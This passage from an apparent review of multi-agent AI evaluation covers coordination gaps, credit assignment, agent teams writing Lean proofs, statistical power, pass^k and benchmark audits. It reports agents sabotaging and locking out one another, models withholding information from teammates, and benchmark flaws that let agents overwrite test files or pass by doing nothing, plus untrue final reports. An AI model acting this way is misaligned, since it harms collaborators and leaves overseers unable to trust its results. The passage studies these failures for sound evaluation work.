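Many models that solved mazes well alone did much worse in pairs. Some small models that did well alone failed almost completely with certain partners. Pairs often did better when the stronger model went first, and letting it begin before handing over to the weaker one closed much of the gap. One plausible reason is that the first messages settle how the partners describe positions in the maze, and a clear system helps both.

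These models are from 2025 or earlier. Cross-play tests of newer models have had mixed results. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found a substantial gap between self-play and cross-play in most of its simple games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports better cross-play scores than earlier methods in OvercookedV2, but not in Hanabi.

### Tracing a team's score to its members

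When a merged program fails, CooperBench counts the failure against both agents, even if only one of them broke a promise. One way to find out how much each member contributes is to replace members one at a time and measure the team again. Suppose that a planner and a coder work together, and that an evaluator has a weak and a strong model for each role. The scores in this invented example are:

| | Weak coder | Strong coder |
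|---|---|---|
| **Weak planner** | 30 | 50 |
| **Strong planner** | 40 | 80 |

Upgrading both the planner and the coder raises the score by 50 points, but the credit each one gets depends on which is upgraded first. If the planner is first, it adds 10 points and the coder then adds 40. If the coder is first, it adds 20 points and the planner then adds 30. A common solution, the Shapley value from game theory, is to average each agent's contribution over all possible orders. The planner then gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points and the coder gets (40 + 20) / 2 = 30, which add up to the full 50.

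The average hides how much the planner's contribution depends on the coder. A strong planner adds 10 points with a weak coder and 30 with a strong one, so the 20-point average doesn't match its contribution to either team. For a small team, publishing the scores of all four planner-coder pairs is more informative. This soon becomes impractical for larger teams, because ten roles with two possible models each allow 1,024 combinations.

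The order also matters when researchers divide a gap between causes. *The Specification Gap* (2026) compared one agent writing a piece of software with two agents that each wrote part of it. The two agents had to agree on how to structure the data and, unlike the solo agent, could not see the code that sets up that data. To separate these two causes, the researchers also tested a solo agent without this code and a pair of agents with it.

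Hiding the code lowered the solo agent's score by 11.2 points and the pair's by 15.3. Splitting the work between two agents lowered the score by 15.7 points when the code was visible and 19.8 when it was hidden. The full gap of 31 points, between a solo agent with visible code and a pair with hidden code, is therefore either 15.7 for coordination plus 15.3 for missing information, or 19.8 plus 11.2. The paper concludes that coordination is the larger factor, but the two are almost equal by the first calculation, while coordination is nearly twice as large by the second. Averaging the two calculations gives about 18 points for coordination and 13 for information.

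Researchers can also use a program to replace part of an agent's job instead of the whole agent. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies agents that have to request information from each other and fulfil each other's requests, and it automates each step separately. If a team still does badly when a program makes the requests, the problem is in how the agents fulfil them. Several highly capable models withheld information even though they understood the group's objective and lost nothing by helping.

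The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure called for different remedies, and a team score alone would not have shown which one to try. Models that struggled to carry out the steps doubled their performance when they received an explicit protocol, while those that cooperated poorly improved when they earned a 10% incentive for sharing.

### Newer models and larger groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured how many proposed changes the agents merged into the game and, for each file an agent worked on, how much of it came from other agents.

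Merge rates and the amount of shared work only make sense together. Groups based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. Groups based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined frequent merging with a relatively high degree of shared work. All the games were bad, however, because they did not run at human speed and players could hardly understand the interface. The merge rate therefore measures how smoothly the agents worked, not the quality of the games they made.

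Another experiment in the same report includes a solo baseline. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also had facts that no one else knew. A majority of the group chose the better option about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%, about 15 points above the Mythos 5 groups and more than 60 above the rest. Random choice would have been right half the time, so discussion based on the shared facts led most groups to the worse option.

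Coordination matters less when agents can work independently. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, share what they found and review each other's reports. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), or about 10 flaws per million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when only flaws in each project's core code are counted. The separate agents had to search only that code, while the team found about half of its flaws elsewhere. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so using both methods would find more than using either one.

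Agents do worse when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three agents to each rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning that the others existed. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The truce rate is generous because it includes some runs in which one agent first locked the others out and later reversed this.

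*CLASHarness* (2026) tests models on conflicts between agents that operate computers. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate of the ten models in its main comparison, at 23.5% (95% interval 20.2% to 26.8%), followed by Opus 4.8 at 21.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.8%. Opus 5 passed 11.4% of the hardest tasks. Its average score was 60.9%, so it often got much of a task right without passing. These figures show that such conflicts are difficult for current models, but calculating a coordination gap would also require one agent's score on the same work without the conflict.

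### Teams that completed formal proofs

In the autumn of 2026, large teams of agents wrote complete proofs of famous theorems in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that software can verify each step. This work was far more demanding than a CooperBench task.

In September, Anthropic published such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on, and they kept each proof in a separate file to avoid editing the same code. Anthropic says every statement also had a plain-language description, which helped agents find and reuse earlier results. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University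 lab behind the platform, the proof involved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to do the same without Prove2Me. A lead agent had to divide the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. All the agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Each agent also had its own branch of the code, and a program checked its submissions to the shared version.

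Axiom Math, an AI company, completed a proof of the classification of finite simple groups in October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a project in which the company's engineers and mathematicians directed AI agents.

| | Fermat, September | Fermat, November | Finite simple groups, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
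| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About one-seventh of that | 43.1 million lines |
| Tool or plan supplied by people | Prove2Me | 60 statements to prove, a shared database, and lead and helper roles | An initial blueprint |
| Human direction during the work | Some | None | Staff directed the agents |

Anthropic reports that the people in the September run occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Axiom's staff were more involved. The blueprint that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* gave their agents a plan to start from.

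These successes are compatible with the poor results in CooperBench, because formal proofs are unusually easy to divide. Once two agents agree on the exact statement of an intermediate theorem, one can prove it while the other uses it, and it doesn't matter how the proof works. Lean also rejects any incomplete proof, so an agent can't mislead its partners by reporting unfinished work as done. These features deal with two of the main problems in CooperBench, incompatible designs and broken commitments. Agents can still choose a statement that is useless or doesn't express the intended claim, so the agents in the September run also checked each other's statements.

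The November team needed less help from people, but people still designed much of its coordination. They chose the 60 statements, appointed a lead and set up the automatic checks. They also supplied 47 results from the September proof, and a program sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left. The November team used about a third as many tokens as the September team, but it also had a newer model and the 47 earlier results, so the comparison can't show whether a general database works better than Prove2Me.

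Other teams have had trouble managing themselves. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had agents coordinate through one shared file, with a lock to stop two from claiming the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. A better way to avoid clashes helped, but without a hierarchy the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Although this suggests that a team needs a leader, appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's game experiment. A leader may help only when the job divides into parts that someone can check, as a proof does.

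Measuring how much a team's design contributes to its success requires running the same job under several arrangements. *Worse Together* (2026) makes this comparison with Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Agents work as a team of equals with messages, as a team of equals without messages, with a coordinator, or alone. The difference between the two teams of equals measures the value of messages, and the coordinator condition measures what a designed role adds.

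The formal proofs lack a comparison with a single agent given the same resources. The November team used about 2 billion tokens. If all 1,000 agents worked for the full 28.7 hours, one agent working at the same speed would need more than three years. A coordination gap based only on success doesn't measure the time saved. Two agents that succeed slightly less often than one may still be better if they finish much sooner and their result is easy to check.

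## Making results precise and repeatable

In many comparisons, agents' scores differ by only a few percentage points, as with the top two agents in SWE-INTERACT. A gap of that size can come from the agents or from other differences between the two sets of sessions. Evaluators can calculate in advance how large a study must be to distinguish these causes.

### What makes a score vary

| Source | What changes | Main remedy |
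|---|---|---|
| Agent | The same agent takes different steps on the same task | Repeated runs |
| Task | Some tasks are harder, or suit one agent better | More tasks, and the same tasks for every agent |
| Partner | People differ in skill and patience, and may ask weak agents for easier things | More people, and the same people for every agent |
| Rater | One rater is stricter than another, or stricter on some days | Several raters, and items with known answers |
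| Order | The first agent changes what people expect of the second | Different orders for different people |
| Learning | People get better at the task, or tired of it | Different orders, and practice sessions |
| Models and software | A provider updates a model, or a website changes its layout | Fixed versions and saved environments |

Randomness alone can change an agent's score by as much as the improvements that many papers report. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 set-ups of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each set-up's best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Even with the temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses its words) set to zero, one agent scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small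 early differences led to different solutions.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis in which detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

An agent's total score can also be stable while its results on individual scenarios vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one agent whose total scores had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of 32 combinations of scenario and user persona, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only sometimes. A developer checking whether a change fixed a particular scenario therefore has to run that scenario several times, even if the total score barely varies.

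### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose that *m* people each do *t* tasks with an agent. The variance of their average score is

variance = σ²(between people)/*m* + σ²(residual)/(*mt*).

The first term comes from lasting differences between people, such as skill. The second comes from everything that varies between one person's sessions, including the task and the agent's randomness. Giving each person more tasks reduces only the second term.

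Take a standard deviation of 0.20 between people and 0.45 within, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0. These values would fit an agent that succeeds about 59% of the time. If each person does four tasks, one person's average has a variance of

0.20² + 0.45²/4 = 0.0400 + 0.0506 = 0.0906.

An evaluator wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two agents with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. The number of people needed for each agent is

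*m* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0906 / 0.05² ≈ 570.

The 2 is there because both agents' averages are uncertain, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to the 80% power.

With eight tasks each, the number of people needed falls only to about 410 per agent, while sessions rise from about 2,280 to 3,280. Even with unlimited tasks per person, the study would need about 250 people per agent. Extra tasks therefore save money only if recruiting a person costs much more than running another session.

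The calculation assumes that different people use each agent, that both groups are the same size and equally variable, and that each person's tasks are a fresh random selection from a large pool. It also assumes that nobody drops out and that people don't learn from one task to the next.

Most studies with people are far smaller. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants in user studies at leading venues such as CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Under the assumptions above, an evaluator with 20 people per agent could reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

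Researchers also lose participants. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) excluded 209 of 551 people, or 38%, from one of its experiments. At that rate, an evaluator would have to recruit about 920 people per agent to keep 570. The exclusions were uneven. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group that worked without AI, possibly because they weren't used to looking for text on the screen. Uneven exclusions can bias a comparison in the same way as missing ratings, because the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

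For more complicated designs, researchers can choose a sample size by simulating the study instead of using a formula. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people, put in the expected effects, and generated artificial data for 100 to 500 participants. About 300 participants gave more than 80% power. The model included each trial's position in the session, which helps separate learning and fatigue from the effect under study.

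### Why sessions are not independent

One person's sessions resemble each other, so a fourth session with a skilled user adds less information than a first session with somebody new. An evaluator who treated every session in the worked example as independent would calculate that about 1,520 sessions per agent are enough, or 380 people with four tasks each. That study would have about 63% power instead of 80%.

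The same mistake produces false discoveries. Two equally good agents would appear significantly different about 11% of the time with four tasks each and about 18% with eight, instead of 5%. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) points out that having each participant do 12 tasks helped to estimate that person's usual speed but added no information about how people differ. With 10 people per group, the study had only about 47% power even for an effect as large as the one it observed.

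Tasks can cause the same problem as people. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeded in 48% of the 400 attempts. The standard error, the typical size of the error in an average, was 7.3 percentage points, but treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave only 2.5 points.

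The right figure also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The 7.3-point figure applies if the 20 tasks represent a larger population of tasks. If the evaluator wants to know only how the agent does on these 20, the standard error is about 2.0 points. Repeating them more times can make that error arbitrarily small, but can't show how the agent would do on other tasks.

When many people work on the same few tasks, both kinds of clustering occur at once. *Lost in Simulation* gave all its human participants the same 18 tasks, so recruiting thousands more people would not have shown whether its results hold for other requests. Research on testing people found long ago that more tasks are needed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a person's result in a practical test depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get.

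### Using the same people and tasks for both agents

In a crossed design, each person works with both agents, so lasting differences between people cancel out. In the worked example, having each person do two of their four tasks with each agent would reduce the total number of people needed from 1,140 to about 640. This assumes that the difference between the agents is the same for everyone. The study would need more people if some work much better with one agent and others with the other.

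Testing agents on the same tasks can make a comparison even more precise. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks. Its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference was only 1.2 points because both versions attempted the same tasks. With separate sets of tasks, it would have been about 4.5 points.

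When the participants are people, a crossed design introduces order and learning effects. Suppose everyone scores 5 points higher in their second session, whichever agent they use. If all participants start with agent A, agent B will seem 5 points better than it is. The standard remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with each agent. Both averages then rise by 2.5 points, so the difference between them is correct.

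Counterbalancing fails if one agent teaches people more than the other does. Suppose A asks such good questions that its users learn to write complete requests. People then do 8 points better with B after using A, but only 2 points better with A after using B. Since half the people use each agent second, B's average rises by 4 points and A's by 1, which biases the comparison by 3 points in B's favor. An evaluator can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, before anyone has used the other agent, but that comparison needs as many people as a design in which each person uses only one agent.

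Crossing also matters for raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the consistency of ratings, separates errors that shift every score from errors that change the ranking. A strict rater who marks every agent lowers all the scores without changing the ranking. If that rater marks only one agent, only that agent's score drops, which can change the ranking.

### Succeeding every time

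A high average doesn't show whether an agent is dependable. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and one that solves every task 70% of the time both average 70%, but the second has only a 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% chance of solving the same task four times in a row.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this with τ-bench, called pass^k ("pass hat k"), which is the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

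pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With six successes in eight trials, there are 70 ways to choose four trials, and 15 of them contain only successes. So pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The evaluator calculates this for each task and then averages over tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu show that raising the success rate to the fourth power, which gives 32% for a rate of 6/8, produces an estimate that is too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses this shortcut for a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each. It reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, but the model solved only 44 tasks (8.7%) on all 20 attempts.

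Even so, the benchmark shows how far average success and dependability can differ. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra was second at 46.9%, although it ranked fifth on average success, with 58.3%.

In τ-bench, pass^k can't show whether inconsistent results come from the agent or the simulated user, because the user's messages also vary from trial to trial. Suppose one agent succeeds only when the user mentions a certain detail, which happens in three out of four trials on average. Another agent is always given the detail but fails a quarter of the time through its own mistakes. Both have a pass^4 of about 32%, but the first agent needs to learn to ask for the detail, while the second needs to stop making mistakes.

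*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) reports that the original settings were a temperature of 0 for the agent and 0.7 for the simulated user, so much of the variation may have come from the user. If agents also vary at temperature 0, as Bjarnason and colleagues found, the user can't account for all of it.

Evaluators can separate variation in the agent from variation in the user by saving a conversation partway through and running the agent from that point many times. They can also remove the user altogether, as Barres and colleagues did in τ²-Bench, but then the agent no longer needs to communicate. A figure that combines both sources of variation may be more useful to a company whose customers vary.

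Pass^k is even harder to measure with real people. Nobody can do the same task eight times as if for the first time, so the evaluator needs eight people, and differences between them also lower the result.

### Three ways to repeat a study

"Reproducible" can mean three different things, and a study can pass one test and fail the next.

**Repeating the analysis** means running the same calculations on the same data. It requires the data and preferably the code, but no new sessions, and it catches plain mistakes. The PULSE study's correlation between users' ratings and benchmark scores fails this test because recalculating it from the published numbers changes its sign.

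**Rerunning the procedure** means collecting new sessions in the same way. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did this in their study of simulated customers with three separate groups of people. The best simulator's score on their index had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the three groups. The next best listed, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 1.3 points lower, so the order of these two is uncertain, but both are far below the human level.

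**Reaching the same conclusion with new people** is the hardest test, especially if the new study also uses different tasks or a different design. Hanabi players clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play in 2021, but the larger 2025 study did not find the same clear preference. Neither study is necessarily wrong, since the preference may depend on who plays and how the researchers ask.

Researchers in language processing have been reproducing published evaluations for years. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report on the fifth in a series of projects in which teams submit reproductions of earlier evaluations. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, point out that two runs of the same experiment can give different results because they sample different items or evaluators,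 or because somebody ran one of them badly. Larger samples help only with the differences caused by sampling.

### What it costs to hold things fixed

**Model versions.** An evaluator should record the exact version of every model, including the one that plays the user, since *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that changing only the simulated user moved the same agent's average score from 0.644 to 0.796. Evaluators can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, but they lose access to a hosted model if the company withdraws it. Even a version that stays available becomes less relevant as people move to newer ones. Running the old and new versions side by side for a while at least shows how much of a change in scores comes from the switch.

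**Reference items for raters.** Mixing in items with known answers shows how accurate raters are and whether they become stricter over time. DeepMind's team used such items in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* and concluded that its raters' errors added little variance. But such errors also shrink differences. If raters get 90% of successes and 90% of failures right, an agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time will score

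0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%,

and one that succeeds 80% of the time will score 74%. A true gap of 20 points becomes 16. An evaluator can correct for this if the error rates are the same for every agent. The price is that raters spend paid time on items that say nothing about the agents.

Keeping partners on a server, as Dizdarević and colleagues do with their Hanabi proxies, gives every team the same test. But outsiders can't inspect the partners, and no one can repeat the test if the server closes.

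Releasing the full record of each session, called its trajectory, lets others rescore old runs when they find a fault in the tests, without paying for new ones. But the records may contain private code, voices or personal information shown on screen. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, and taking out everything sensitive can leave too little to check. Owners can instead keep the records private and run analysis code that outside researchers send in, but this takes staff time and depends on their cooperation.

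### Reporting standards and the errors they would catch

Xuan and colleagues propose five principles for interactive evaluations:

1. **Describe the whole system and the evidence.** The name of the model is not enough, because its tools, memory and instructions also affect the score. The report should state what the evaluators recorded and which claims the record supports.
2. **Describe the protocol.** This covers the starting states, the actions allowed, what the agent can see, how the partner behaves, when a session stops, what is random, and what carries over or resets between sessions.
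3. **Test disruption and repair.** Evaluations should include ambiguity, misleading feedback and partial failures, and measure whether the agent recovers.
4. **Report outcome, process and risk separately.**
5. **Share infrastructure without settling on one format.** Common record formats and replay tools make results easier to check, but a field with only one kind of test would define competence too narrowly.

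They also ask evaluators to report how much scores vary across random seeds, environments, users, disruptions and starting states, and to check whether their conclusions still hold with a different judge or partner.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill, or fail despite having it. Seven had scoring that could count a failure as a success, or the reverse. All ten had gaps in their reporting.

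| Error in the 2025 audit | Effect | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench rewards an agent for changing nothing when a request is impossible | An agent that sends empty replies passes 38% of airline tasks, more than GPT-4o did | Testing an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer lets agents overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task | Checking what agents can change |
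| KernelBench varies the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout | Scores about 31 points too high | Better tests |
| OSWorld relies on live websites, which changed | 13 of 46 Chrome tasks broken, and one agent's score 28 points too low | A frozen copy of the websites |

Xuan and colleagues' principles would have helped most with OSWorld, because readers could have seen from a dated description of the environment that the websites might have changed. A list of allowed actions might have drawn attention to the problem in SWE-Lancer. Reporting the process separately would have shown an agent passing τ-bench tasks without doing anything, and Xuan and colleagues also recommend auditing suspiciously efficient trajectories. But a benchmark could follow all five principles and still have the fault in KernelBench, since describing a bad test fully doesn't fix it. Zhu and colleagues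 address this in their own checklist, which calls for designers to verify the tests, keep agents away from the answers and include simple baselines.

The τ-bench fault also inflates the airline scores in the studies of simulated users. It matters less when researchers compare people with simulators on the same tasks than when someone quotes a success rate on its own. Zhou, Sun and colleagues make this point about their own results.

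A newer audit, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), checks individual results instead of benchmark designs. It covered 84 passes by five agent set-ups on a benchmark of long professional tasks. For each pass, the researchers tested whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same result again, whether the agent had actually computed its answer, whether its final report was true, and whether five new runs all landed in the same band (pass, partial or fail). Only 19 passes (23%) met all four conditions. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42% of 180 passes did.

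The other passes weren't necessarily false. Sediqin and colleagues count a result as failing if they can't rerun its grader, and their stability condition is strict. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time would pass all five new runs only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Instability was also the main cause of failure on Terminal-Bench. The audit shows the value of releasing records, because three of its four checks needed only saved trajectories, outputs and grading code.

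Audits are most useful before anyone publishes a score. *EnvOS* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, reports 11 kinds of defect in its own protocol, seven of which had already produced recorded verdicts on models.
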